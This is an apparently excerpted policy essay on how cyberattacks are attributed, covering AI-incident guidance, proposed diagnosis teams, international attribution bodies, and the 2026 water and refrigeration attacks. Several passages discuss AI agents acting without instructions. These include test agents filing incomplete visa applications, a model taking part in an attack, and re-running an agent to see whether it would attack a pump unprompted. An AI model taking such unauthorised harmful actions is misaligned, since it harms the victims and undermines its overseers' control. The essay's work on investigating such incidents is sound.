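The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. In October, it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Companies are asked to tell those affected and notify the government. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices also call for companies to share timelines and transcripts of the incident with the victims' responders, and to send voluntary reports to the NIST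 centre and the NSA.

The guidance covers significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent. Obeying a stranger's hidden instructions on a web page doesn't count, because someone did instruct the agent. A company may therefore need to know who directed the agent before it can classify the incident, and it probably won't know in the first days. It would do better to report the incident as both a possible attack and a possible loss of control, and correct the label later.

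### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to coordinate federal policy and review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its announced duties do not include investigating particular attacks. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations.

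Clayton has used stronger language than the Force's tasks suggest. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he says a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that the Force is considering mandatory reporting. He was responding partly to tests in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The government told Anthropic to help those affected fix their systems.

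The Force could still improve investigations by making companies report sooner. It would be an odd choice to run the investigations, since Trump also gave it the job of keeping America ahead in AI. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies under its own powers.

### The first 72 hours of a joint diagnosis

A joint diagnosis team would bring the plant's engineers, government investigators and AI developers together before they settle on separate explanations. The October guidance tells companies what to keep and share but doesn't create such a team. Three days is also very little time. ICS-CERT took 13 days to reject the reported attack on the Illinois pump, and Spain's search for an attacker took 49. The team could produce only a first assessment, and its schedule might look like this:

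| Hours | Work | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Engineers copy the PLC's program and memory, and the team asks AI and cloud companies to preserve their records | OT engineers on call, and a contact at each company who answers at night |
| 6–24 | Developers search their logs for the commands recorded at the plant | Legal authority and an agreed form of request |
| 24–48 | Analysts compare any match with secret intelligence, while engineers test for faults | Cleared staff and a secure place to work |
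| 48–72 | The team re-runs the AI agent and writes its assessment | The exact model version, its instructions and tools, and rules for recording dissent |

The team could send each large developer the command, the address and a two-minute window around 02:19, and ask only whether there was a match, so legal access need not mean reading everybody's prompts. A match would justify a demand for the account and its earlier prompts. If no developer found one, the attacker might have used an open-weight model or no AI at all.

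American law generally lets communications companies voluntarily disclose customers' records in an emergency that threatens life. Otherwise, investigators usually need a subpoena, court order or warrant. A chlorine overdose might qualify as such an emergency, but an overflowing tank probably wouldn't. How these rules apply to AI companies is less settled, and lawyers should work this out before an attack.

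Engineers who know the plant are hard to find at short notice. Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas, gives water utilities free help from Dragos, Forescout, Microsoft and other companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It is meant to find weaknesses before an attack, but the companies' engineers could also help a diagnosis team because they would already know what the equipment normally does.

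The team would also need people who can read both developer logs and secret intelligence. About 250 prospective CISA employees were waiting for security clearances in September, according to IBTimes UK. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. The same shortage would affect a diagnosis team. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that the government expand its AI expertise.

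A developer may replace a model during the investigation, so it has to save the version that was running at the time of the attack. Under the October guidance, it should also preserve intermediate versions from training, the agent's environment, network logs and the actions its controls rejected. With these, the team could give the agent the same task again and see whether it attacks the pump without being told to.

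One re-run would prove little. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Suppose the agent attacks the pump in 3 per cent of runs. The chance that it doesn't attack in any of 20 re-runs is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54 per cent. The team would need 99 re-runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack at least once. Seeing it would show that the agent could have attacked without an order, but the team would still need the original records to show that nobody gave one.

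Members of a group that pools evidence will sometimes disagree, and compromise wording can hide who disagreed and why. In 2002 an American intelligence assessment treated Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else, and it was right. The public version said some specialists disagreed but did not name the department.

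A diagnosis team could avoid this by recording a separate answer and confidence level for each of the five questions. Members who disagreed would state which evidence they read differently and what would change their minds. An OT engineer who still suspects a stuck float shouldn't have to defer to an intelligence officer who knows more about foreign hackers.

### Self-investigation and secret evidence

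Critics object that this arrangement would let AI companies investigate themselves. Johnson points out that developers control the scope, terms and timing of outside investigations such as METR's. That control matters even when a company doesn't invent anything, because it can leave a convenient explanation in place, as Microsoft's slow correction shows.

Leaving developers out would be worse, because nobody else can read their systems as quickly. Air-crash investigators face the same difficulty with aircraft manufacturers. In the United States, the manufacturer helps gather the facts, but the National Transportation Safety Board decides the probable cause. A diagnosis team could treat AI developers the same way. The developers would search and explain their logs, and people with no stake in the result would write the conclusion.

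Records that a developer can't secretly alter would also help, and the October guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs. For example, the developer could calculate a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs and deposit it with an outsider. If anyone later changed a line, the fingerprint would no longer match. This can't reveal an event that the developer never logged, so the team would still have to compare the logs with the victim's.

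The guidance also recommends that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. METR, by contrast, had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which that model had taken part.

Legal advice may discourage companies from sharing evidence. National Law Review's article on the guidance, written by lawyers, suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that the company can keep some findings confidential. This is sensible for a company that expects a lawsuit, but a victim may need those findings. Subpoenas like those in Markey's bill would help, though they don't automatically override legal privilege. Protecting companies that share facts quickly, as the 2015 law does, might get the evidence sooner.

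Outsiders can't examine secret intelligence. In August 2026, Iranian hackers were reported to have shut down a British power plant for several days in July, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that nobody disclosed which plant. An independent engineer who doubts the story therefore can't inspect the equipment or interview the operator.

A diagnosis team could reduce this problem by writing its technical findings first, using only evidence it can publish, and adding the intelligence in a separate assessment. Readers could then see what the published evidence supports on its own. Cleared reviewers from outside the agencies could check the secret evidence and say whether it supports the confidence level. The public would still have to trust these reviewers, and the government could choose ones who were likely to agree with it, though this would be harder if the opposition in the legislature chose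 some of them.

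## Proposals for an international attribution body

Private organisations, including news media, make most of the public accusations of state hacking. *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, examines 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018 listed as state-sponsored by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Private organisations alone had publicly attributed 48 of them, governments alone had attributed 15, and both had attributed seven. Nobody had publicly attributed the other 12. The list probably overstates how often attacks are attributed, because it is unlikely to include an attack that nobody can link to a state.

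A government accused of an attack can easily dismiss the accusation, since the accuser is often a rival state or a company with customers there. Several proposals would therefore set up an attribution body to investigate attacks and report who was responsible, independently of any one government.

### Three designs

According to CyberScoop, Microsoft suggested an international attribution body in 2016 that would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and include experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. In April 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, still wanted governments to take part, calling for a "public-private group" in the company's *Growing consensus on the need for an international treaty*.

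Microsoft's undated policy paper *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* proposes a non-governmental body made up mainly of forensic experts, with technology companies supplying much of the data. The body could consult government experts, but no government could veto a report. It would examine only the most serious state-backed attacks, such as those on power and water utilities.

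Microsoft also paid for *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND that proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations. The consortium would exclude governments because they often keep their evidence secret and make accusations for political reasons, and because they would steer it away from their own operations. Governments could still volunteer information. Leaving them out would also let the consortium start work without a treaty, which might take many years to negotiate.

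Milton Mueller and his colleagues at Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project liked the idea but favoured a looser network of universities, security companies and civil society groups. In August 2019 the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace held a workshop on such a network for about two dozen people, including one Chinese and one Russian participant. The project's *Just the facts building an independent attribution institution* (2019) describes one plan, in which members would choose an incident, spend up to 12 months establishing the facts and review one another's work. Each organisation would then decide for itself whether to name a culprit.

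The organisers disagreed about whether the network should only establish facts or also say who was responsible. At a meeting in Berlin that November, Serge Droz of ICT4Peace said that civil society groups wanted facts because these helped them find victims, and that victims might go into hiding if the network also made accusations. Mueller wanted a joint conclusion, because governments would otherwise draw whatever conclusions they liked. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2019 Day 4 Convention Hall I C Meeting on Cyber Accountability* (2019) has a transcript. Droz's worry makes most sense for spying on activists. After an attack on a power grid, the victim is already known, so Mueller has the better case.

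| | Microsoft's policy paper | RAND | Academic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mainly forensic experts | 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations | Universities, security companies and civil society groups |
| Access to evidence | Agreements with technology companies, and government experts as needed | The victim's network, and whatever others volunteer | Whatever each participant can contribute |
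| Standard of proof | No fixed threshold, but outside experts review the findings | No fixed threshold, but each finding has a confidence level | No fixed threshold, but participants review one another's work |
| Publication | Data and findings | All findings, including dissents | Agreed facts, with any accusation left to each participant |
| Funding | Not specified | Charities at first and later perhaps the UN, or else technology companies | No permanent source, though Germany's foreign ministry paid for the 2019 workshop |

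RAND suggests funding the body through the UN or technology companies, but neither source fits well with its argument for independence. The UN gets its money from the same governments that RAND wants to exclude. Technology companies sell the software and networks that attackers exploit, so they might prefer a report that blames a foreign spy to one that focuses on a flaw in their product. Grindal and colleagues also point out that none of the proposals they reviewed addresses why private companies would take part. Some security companies can investigate as well as most states can, and they would presumably want payment.

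Other designs would put governments in charge. Grindal and colleagues describe an Atlantic Council proposal for a council of states that would judge cyberattacks that are as serious as armed conflict, and a Russian think tank's proposal for an international cyber court. A ruling from either body might carry more legal weight than a report by academics, but rival governments would first have to agree to create the body.

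### A blackout, from referral to report

Suppose intruders open circuit breakers at several substations one January night and cut power to 300,000 homes for six hours. The commands come from a rented server in a neighbouring country, and the affected country's government suspects the neighbour's intelligence service.

Under RAND's rules, only a victim can ask for an investigation, though the consortium decides who counts as one. After an attack on a power grid, the grid company, the government and the customers might all qualify. RAND suggests a rule for accepting requests like that of the US Supreme Court, where four of the nine justices are enough to accept a case. The same proportion of a 27-member consortium would be 12. Microsoft's body would agree to investigate a grid attack if it suspected that a state was responsible. The academic network might refuse, because Droz wanted to try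 the method first on an incident that was "not too political".

The case might also never begin if the grid company feared lawsuits from its customers, or if the government told it to keep quiet until intelligence agencies had finished their own inquiry.

If the company does ask for help, RAND would send a small team, often of fewer than ten people, to examine its logs under a confidentiality agreement. The team might establish within weeks how the intruders reached the breakers, but it would then need records from the company that rented out the server. None of the three designs gives investigators the power to demand these records, and a hosting company may refuse to release a customer's data without a court order, so many investigations would probably stall at this point.

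RAND proposes that members analyse the evidence separately before comparing conclusions, and give less weight to clues that are easy to fake. They could still all repeat an error in earlier research. Timo Steffens, who has written a book on attribution, described a common shortcut in the Internet Governance Project's *Workshop synopsis building transnational attribution day 1* (2020). After the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, analysts matched the malware to known groups and relied on earlier work that had tied those groups to countries. If the earlier work on a group is wrong, members who independently match a blackout to that group could all accuse the wrong government.

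Suppose investigators of an attack on substations find a good match, but only an intercepted phone call could show who ordered the attack. The consortium RAND proposed could say it needed government intelligence, or publish a low-confidence finding. The body Microsoft proposed could ask government experts, but outsiders might then be unable to check its answer. The academic network in the 2019 plan would publish only what happened at the substations.

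Before publishing, RAND's proposed consortium would show its main findings to the parties concerned and give them a fixed period to reply. If its members still disagreed, it would publish majority and minority opinions. The academic network might not finish until the following winter, and one member might then blame the neighbour while another declined to.

### Where AI developers would fit

All three designs date from before AI agents could carry out most of an attack. If agents opened the breakers, the most useful evidence might be the AI developer's logs, which the grid company doesn't have.

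Under RAND's proposed membership rules, an AI developer could join as a technology company and could withdraw from a case that involved its own model. The investigators would still depend on the developer for the model's logs. Government AI institutes could not be members, but they could volunteer their test results. The body Microsoft proposed could consult these institutes as government experts.

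Microsoft's focus on state-backed attacks is a bigger problem. Investigators may not know for weeks whether anyone ordered an attack. If the evidence began to point to an AI acting without instructions, the case would fall outside the body's main purpose, even though a neutral finding could clear a neighbouring state suspected of the attack. RAND's consortium would suit such a case better because it would also investigate attackers who don't work for a state.

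Under RAND's proposal, only victims could refer a case, so a developer that found its own agents had attacked someone could not ask for an investigation. The victim might not know it had been attacked, as with Australia's Medicare portal. A simple remedy would be to let developers refer cases as well, perhaps with the victim's consent.

Newer proposals are narrower. Senator Markey's investigative board would be an American body, and the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange would pool warning signs reported by companies. An international attribution body could use the exchange's data to look for evidence that no victim has, but companies might share less with the exchange if they expected a public verdict to follow.

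### Chemical weapons, flight MH17 and nuclear tests

Investigators in other fields already do parts of this work.

| Body | Mandate | Time to report | Response of the accused state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and Identification Team of the chemical weapons organisation | Identify who used chemical weapons in Syria | Three years after the attacks in its first report, and ten months after it began work | Syria refused to cooperate and rejected the findings |
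| Joint investigation of flight MH17 | Find and prosecute whoever shot down the airliner in July 2014 | Just over two years to trace the missile to Russia, and almost four to name the military unit it came from | Russia denied involvement and offered other explanations |
| Nuclear test monitoring network | Detect and locate possible nuclear explosions | Little more than an hour for first estimates of North Korea's test in February 2013 | North Korea announced the test itself |

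The UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) jointly investigated chemical attacks in Syria until Russia vetoed the renewal of the inquiry in 2017. The OPCW's members got round the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In April 2020, the team created as a result found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires, and an international attribution body might need a similar one.

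The OPCW can also send samples to more than 20 certified laboratories in different countries, so nobody has to rely on just one. Droz said this kind of independent testing had inspired him. Copying a grid company's logs and sending them to 20 laboratories would be easy, but it would prove less than testing for sarin, which leaves chemical traces that are hard to fake. An intruder can alter a log before anyone copies it, and all the laboratories would then study the same forgery.

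Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine investigated the downing of MH17. Others could check their evidence, as Davis and colleagues note. The open-source research group Bellingcat supported the official findings and made them more precise. It could do this because people had photographed and filmed the missile launcher on the road. The public has no such record of an intruder's commands, so outsiders could check a report on the blackout only if the investigators published enough of the logs.

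The nuclear test network is fast because its sensors are always running. It gives governments only the location, time and size of an event, and they decide whether it was a nuclear test. The location usually identifies the suspect, since a country normally tests on its own territory, but the location of a rented server is little evidence of who rented it. A similar network for power grids could still give every government the same record of an attack within hours. Grid companies would have to install the sensors beforehand and share some of the data with foreigners, which many governments would probably forbid.

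### Secrecy, denial, delay and capture

Droz himself raised one of the main objections, that the last step of attribution, from a computer to the person behind it, typically requires intelligence that states are unwilling to share. But private investigators have sometimes managed without it, as FireEye did when it traced the Triton intrusion to an institute in Moscow. An attribution body could be useful even if it solved only cases like that, provided it admitted when it could not identify the attacker.

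At the Berlin meeting, an adviser from Cuba's communications ministry suggested that states deposit secret evidence with an independent organisation, which would rule on whether it was valid without disclosing it. This would protect sources from public exposure, but an intelligence service would still have to show its best material to foreigners. It might agree to show it to experts from a few allied states, but rival states would then have little reason to trust the ruling.

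The accused state will almost certainly deny responsibility, but a finding can still persuade other governments to act, as they did when the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. Davis and colleagues argue that published technical evidence produced general agreement about MH17 and the 2010 sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, although Russia and North Korea denied responsibility. They overstate the agreement about the *Cheonan*. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, but the UN Security Council condemned the attack without saying that North Korea was responsible.

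A minister who has to respond to a blackout within days cannot wait for a slow finding. An attribution body could publish the technical facts early and name a culprit later, but it could not promise to name one in time. A late finding can still support sanctions or a court case. In July 2025, 11 years after flight MH17 was shot down, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible.

Banning government members, as RAND proposed, would not by itself prevent governments from capturing the body, because they can also put pressure on companies. Mueller said people in the West told him not to invite the Russians and Chinese, who in turn objected to anything close to Microsoft or the American government. RAND's examples of possible members included the Russian firm Kaspersky and the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, alongside American companies. That mix would be even harder to assemble now,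 because the United States banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. In *Microsoft Proposes an Independent Body for Making Attribution Judgments*, Lin doubted that such a body could play a meaningful role, though he said he would "love to be wrong".

Funding an attribution body from many sources would make it harder to capture, and publishing dissents would make capture easier to spot. The best protection may be to keep other investigators at work, so that companies and other governments could still contradict the body if a government gained control of it. The law professor Kristen Eichensehr told the 2020 workshop that any new body should supplement the existing ones, because different audiences find different investigators credible. She also warned in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that a central body would need a lot of time and money to establish its credibility,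 while companies already publish faster and often more detailed accounts than governments do.

### The UN's forum and its contact directory

The UN already has a permanent forum on cyber security, which diplomats call the Global Mechanism. The UN's disarmament research institute describes it as a place for state-led discussions (UNIDIR, 2026). At its first full meeting, in July 2026, governments discussed threats, rules of behaviour, international law, ways to build confidence and help for countries with weak defences, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, scheduled meetings of the forum's thematic groups for December.

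Investigating attacks is not on that list, and the forum's rules would make it poorly suited to that work. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that the forum takes all its decisions by consensus. An accused state could therefore block any finding against it. The OPCW could act against Syria only because its members could outvote the objectors.

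Governments have also kept many of the experts an attribution body would need out of UN discussions on cyber rules. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part were blocked, 43 of them after objections from Russia. Any state can block an applicant without giving a reason. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reports that Russia accused some applicants of making politicised assessments, and that European countries also turned away some Russian organisations. States that exclude a security company from these discussions are unlikely to accept its findings about an attack.

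The UN also runs a directory where governments can list the officials other countries should call about an incident. Ngày Nay's *Liên hợp quốc* describes it as a direct channel that helps to reduce misunderstandings. After the blackout, the victim's government could use it to ask its neighbour to shut down the rented server and preserve the records. The directory has no role in deciding who carried out the attack, but the neighbour's reply could help investigators. If the neighbour handed over the customer's payment details within a day, they would have a new lead. They would learn little from a failure to answer, because an innocent government might also be slow or unwilling to cooperate.

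## How governments publish an attribution and what makes it believed

An attribution body would have to publish its findings to be useful, but a government can keep its findings secret. It may know who attacked a power station and choose to complain in private, or say nothing and keep watching the attackers. The political scientist Florian Egloff therefore separates working out what happened from persuading others to accept that account, and a government can do the first well but the second badly.

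### Deciding whether to go public

Egloff and Max Smeets offer a framework for the decision in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021). They want officials to understand the operation, the attacker, the political situation, their allies' positions and the law. Suppose a government concludes that a foreign military unit rewrote the program on the water plant's PLC. A public accusation would warn other utilities and help justify sanctions. But the two countries may be about to start peace talks, prosecutors may hope to arrest one of the officers during a holiday abroad, and the best intercept may belong to an ally that won't release it.

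Egloff and Smeets conclude that more public attribution is not always better, and advise governments to keep a consistent aim while judging the risks case by case. This is sensible, but it also lets a government announce only the cases that suit it.

Several offices usually have to agree before a government publishes an attribution. The agency that collected the intelligence checks whether publication would expose its source, prosecutors check whether it would damage a case, and diplomats consider how the accused state will react. France brings most of these offices together in the Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre (C4). According to the *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, the C4's members are ANSSI itself, the military's cyber command, the defence procurement agency, the foreign and domestic intelligence services, and the foreign ministry.

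The worry about exposing sources is often justified. If a report on the water plant quoted an order that an officer sent at 02:10, his unit would realize that someone was reading its messages and stop using that channel. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for destroying data at Sony Pictures but gave only a short summary of its evidence, and many security specialists were unconvinced. Weeks later the FBI's director added that the attackers had sometimes failed to hide internet addresses that only North Koreans used. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since before the attack. If so, the government could not have published its best evidence without risking that access.

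How much a government needs to reveal depends on what it wants to achieve. It can issue a warning without naming a culprit. When the FBI and EPA told water utilities how to check their PLCs after the July 2026 attacks, the title of their advice mentioned only "malicious cyber actors". To deter an attacker, a government has to identify him and make him believe it could do so again.

### Five forms of public attribution

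Governments can name an attacker in several ways, which differ in how much evidence they expose.

| Form | What readers usually get | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Technical advisory | Methods, internet addresses and traces that utilities can search for | Why the agencies connect these with a government |
| Court filing | Dates, devices, accounts and sometimes suspects' names | Whatever prosecutors hold back, and what the accused would say in reply |
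| Sanctions | Names and a short statement of reasons | Most of the evidence behind the reasons |
| Joint allied statement | A list of governments that agree | Whether each of them examined the evidence |
| Anonymous briefing | Sometimes a detail that no agency would publish | Who is speaking and how he knows |

A technical advisory is the most useful form of attribution for a plant's engineers. One example is *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which CISA, the FBI, the NSA and three other American agencies issued on 7 April. Engineers can use this kind of document to search their own logs. If they find a match, the same attackers may have accessed their plant's systems, but the engineers still have to rely on the agencies' judgement that those attackers are linked to Iran.

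Court filings can be more specific, because an investigator seeking a warrant must swear to facts and describe what they want to search or seize. In August 2026, US court records described a years-long campaign by China-backed hackers. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports that the hackers used compromised internet-connected devices against targets including the Department of Energy and power companies. The owner of a hijacked device could in principle confirm part of such an account. However, a judge who issues a warrant normally hears only the government's side, so such records are not a verdict on who directed the hackers. China is also unlikely to send the accused to an American court to dispute the government's account.

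Sanctions name and penalize those held responsible, but the stated reasons can be only a paragraph long. In March 2026 the EU sanctioned Emennet Pasargad, an Iranian company, over attacks on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the Paris Olympics, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *The EU sanctions several private cyber offensive ecosystem actors* (2026). A sanctioned company can test the evidence by challenging its listing in the EU's courts, though few state hackers are likely to do so.

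Joint statements show political support. In the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint statement on Iranian State Threats and HAYI-claimed attacks* (June 2026), 22 countries condemned Iranian plots, though the statement mostly concerns threats to people's lives rather than hacking. An ally adds more when it gives its own assessment. Industrial Cyber's *US, UK condemn Iranian state-linked hackers for cyber attacks* reports that, after attackers destroyed Albanian government data in 2022, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed that hackers linked to the Iranian state were "almost certainly" responsible, so readers at least knew how sure Britain was.

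### The July attacks on American water systems

The American government has used anonymous briefings, but no formal attribution, for the attacks on its water systems in July 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Development |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Six agencies warn that Iranian-affiliated attackers are targeting PLCs |
| 23 July | The agencies update the warning |
| 26–28 July | Several places in Minnesota report trouble at water plants |
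| 30 July | The FBI and EPA put the number of affected states at seven or more |
| 31 July | President Trump says he does not believe Iran did it |
| 5 August | Unnamed sources tell CBS News that at least 12 states have reported attacks |
| 12 August | Neither Iran nor CyberAv3ngers has claimed the attacks |
| 26 August | News reports carry CISA's count of about 100 targeted water systems |

In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, a water operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. Residents used water from a backup tank for the couple of hours it took workers to get manual control of the pump. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, briefly declared an emergency. Near Atlanta, Clayton County advised people to boil their water after a pumping station failed overnight, and there were outages in New Jersey and Michigan, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities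 a new front*. Rob Lee, who heads Dragos, told NPR he could not recall operations being affected at so many targets at once.

Federal officials nevertheless said there was no sign that anyone had contaminated or disrupted drinking-water supplies. That is true of Braham only if "disrupted" means the taps ran dry.

The published totals count different things. The FBI's figure of 27 counts water providers that had reported attacks. The figure of 12 states in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) came from people familiar with the matter rather than a government statement. The CISA figure that Kovacs reported in *CISA* (2026) covers internet-exposed systems that attackers targeted. Some of those attacks may have failed, so the figure does not mean that attackers shut down 100 waterworks.

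The case for attributing the attacks to Iran rests partly on its earlier behaviour. In the July version of *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers*, the agencies assessed that an Iranian-affiliated group was attacking PLCs to cause disruption in the United States and had succeeded in a few cases. They added that they had previously reported similar activity by CyberAv3ngers, the persona behind the 2023 attacks on Unitronics devices. The United States had also been at war with Iran since February, and nobody seems to have demanded money from the utilities.

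But the agencies published that version three days before the first reported failures in Minnesota, so it can't be a finding about those failures. It raises the prior odds that Iran was responsible for the next such attack, but it also described what to do for anyone who wanted to imitate Iran. The war is similarly ambiguous evidence, because it gave Iran a motive but also made it an obvious country for others to frame.

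Ynet's *Iran suspected in cyberattack on US water systems*, citing The New York Times, reports that Iran was the leading suspect in a preliminary inquiry but that officials had no conclusive evidence. An unnamed specialist told NPR that intelligence connected the attacks with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. This may be true, but outsiders can't tell whether the specialist had seen the intelligence or heard about it from a colleague.

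Trump offered another suspect without giving evidence, saying, "I think Minnesota is behind it." The state's governor, Tim Walz, a Democrat who had run against Trump's ticket in 2024, replied that this was what modern warfare looks like. Federal officials then said privately that Iran was still the main suspect. The mayor of Braham, Nate George, said the authorities were "pretty confident" about Iran but reluctant to say so publicly.

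A formal attribution to Iran would now contradict the president, which could make officials slower to publish one. The delay doesn't prove this, since such investigations can take months anyway.

Others dropped the qualification. On 18 August the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published a set of charts titled *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026). Its summary describes the attacks as Iranian and "months in the making", although the US government had made no formal attribution. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026), published two days later, kept the word "suspected", as did NDTV in November, after France had accused Iran of a different attack. A reader who saw only the CSIS title could easily think that the United States had formally blamed Iran.

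### France blames the Revolutionary Guards

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration equipment at about 700 French sites, most of them supermarkets. Food spoiled, and at least 15 fires broke out. France named a culprit on 9 November.

France made its attribution in several forms at once. The foreign ministry declared that "France is now in a position to attribute these destructive actions to Iran", as quoted in The Tribune's *Unable to manage fridges*. The declaration identified the attackers as Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guards, and called the attack a breach of international law. The C4 published a five-page report with the names and photographs of three men. The Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation and asked for international arrest warrants.

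France used to be more reluctant to name the state behind an attack. When Albania blamed Iran for the 2022 attack, France condemned the attack without mentioning Iran, as i24NEWS's *La France dénonce une "tentative de déstabilisation" de l'Albanie après des cyberattaques* (2022) reports. In April 2025, France blamed the Russian state on the basis of its own intelligence for the first time, according to The Jerusalem Post's *In first, France accuses Russian intelligence of repeated cyber attacks*. In July 2026, it published a diplomatic statement and a technical report from CERT-FR (2026), ANSSI's response team, about spying by Russia's FSB. France's accusation against Iran followed the same pattern, with the prosecutor's case added.

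The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said he wanted to deter anyone "in Iran or elsewhere" who might think of repeating the attack, and he promised European sanctions as well as measures that France might never disclose, according to Boursorama's *Cyberattaque contre des frigos* (2026). The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*, which carries a Reuters report, notes that the announcement came minutes after Reuters revealed that investigators suspected Iran. France can't have written the C4's report in those minutes, but the leak may have led it to publish sooner than it planned.

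The C4 and the prosecutor gave these main clues:

- The attackers' servers had also scouted for industrial equipment made by Schneider Electric, which Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026) lists among the reasons for the attribution.
- Shahid Kaveh had used the same techniques since at least April 2026.
- The servers contained traces of Farsi, and some internet addresses pointed to computers in Iran.
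- CyberbanNews, an outlet that France associates with the unit, publicised the attack on 13 October.

The Farsi is weak evidence, for the same reason as the Cyrillic text in the Triton files. An address in Iran is stronger evidence, although it could belong to a hijacked computer. The CyberbanNews post came after the attack, so its value as evidence depends on whether it contained anything an outsider couldn't have known by then. Press accounts disagree on whether the outlet claimed responsibility or only spread the news.

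The servers are probably the best clue, but they link the refrigerators to Shahid Kaveh only if Shahid Kaveh did the earlier scouting, and readers mostly have to trust the French agencies on that. Reuters could not establish exactly how France had reached its conclusion. The accusations against the three men are also hard to check, and The National's *Inside Iran's cyber-hacking operations* (2026) found little independent corroboration of their backgrounds.

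The C4 was more cautious than the minister, Barrot, who said he could "confirm" that the Guards were responsible. Acento's *Francia convoca al embajador iraní por los ciberataques contra sistemas de refrigeración* (2026) quotes the C4 as describing a set of indications that the Guards instigated the attacks and Shahid Kaveh carried them out. The C4's statement is still a formal finding, and it goes well beyond anything the United States has published about its water systems.

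| | American water systems, July | French refrigeration, October |
|---|---|---|
| Claim by the attackers | None by 12 August | Disputed: an outlet linked to the unit at least publicised the attack |
| Suspicion | Iran is the leading suspect | Microsoft reportedly tied the attack to Iran in private |
| Formal finding | None | France blames Iran's Revolutionary Guards |
| Published evidence about the culprit | Only an earlier advisory on similar attacks | A five-page report and the prosecutor's statement |

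France's finding shouldn't fill the gap in the American case. The agencies treat CyberAv3ngers and Shahid Kaveh as the same group, so a sound French case would make an Iranian attack on American pumps somewhat more plausible, but it would not show who stopped the pump in Braham. Barrot was similarly cautious at home. When asked whether Iran had also attacked a refrigeration contractor for the French blood service, he said he couldn't answer while the investigation continued. His statement also didn't cover the refrigeration failures in at least 11 European countries in early November, although they looked much the same.

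### What research finds about belief

People often judge an accusation by what they already think of the accused. In *Cyberattacks and Public Opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler had about 2,000 Americans choose responses to hypothetical attacks, varying the suspect and how certain the attribution was. Uncertainty made people less willing to retaliate, but they gave allies the benefit of the doubt more readily than rivals. Party loyalty also affected their responses.

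This suggests that an American government could persuade many voters of Iran's guilt with little evidence, so their agreement would not be a sign that the evidence was good.

Marcus Schulzke argued in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* (2018) that people depend heavily on politicians' accounts in the confusion just after an attack. The exchange between Trump and Walz fits his argument. Within days of the failures, voters could pick an explanation by party, and neither man had published anything to help them choose on other grounds.

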